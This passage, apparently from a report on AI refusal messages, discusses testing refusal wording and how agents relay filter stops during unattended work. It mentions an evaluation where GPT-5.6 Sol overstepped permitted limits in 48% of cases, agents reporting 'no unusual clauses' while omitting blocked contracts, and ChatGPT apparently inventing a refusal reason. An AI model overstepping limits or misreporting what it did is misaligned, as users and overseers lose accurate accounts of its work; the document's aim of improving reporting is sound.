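None of the four messages has been tested, but a company could test the first three by showing them to a random half of the users it stops and a generic message to the rest. It could then compare how many in each group finish their task, report a mistake or send the same request again. Kireyev's method wouldn't work for this, because a filter's message doesn't usually vary by chance. For capability hazards, the company would also have to watch for people who use the clearer message to get around the check.

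### When an agent has to pass the message on

A well-worded refusal helps users only if they learn of it. In a chat window the user sees the refusal directly, but an agent may receive it while running a long job unattended, and the user then learns of it only if the agent's report mentions it.

Suppose a user asks an agent to review 40 contracts, and a recitation filter stops it on three. If the agent reports "I found no unusual clauses", the user will assume it checked all 40. An honest report would be "I reviewed 37 of the 40 contracts and found no unusual clauses. A recitation filter stopped my review of the other three, listed below, so someone still needs to check them." Developers can instruct their agents to report stops this way.

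An agent that respects a limit may still fail to report it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model stays within its permitted limits when a task is very hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without safeguards, overstepped them in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Even a perfect score on this test doesn't show that an agent tells anyone it was stopped, so evaluators should also check its final report against a record of what blocked it.

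The program running the agent receives each API response, so developers can have it count the filter stops and attach a list of them to the final report, whatever the model writes. This matters more when several agents share a job. If a report of a stop has to pass through three agents and each mentions it 90% of the time, the user will hear about it only 73% of the time, whereas a shared log would preserve it. The program can still miss refusals that a model writes as ordinary text, so the agents need instructions to report those.

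The agent should pass on the reason it received. It should not make one up, as ChatGPT seems to have done when a user asked about "d@vid m@yer". It should also say what it did instead. A user who reads "I downloaded the license after a filter blocked my copy" can check the file, and one who reads "I reworded the license" can undo a mistake. The agent can leave most stops for its final report, but if the next step is hard to reverse, such as publishing the program or sending the refund, it should tell the user about the stop before it continues.
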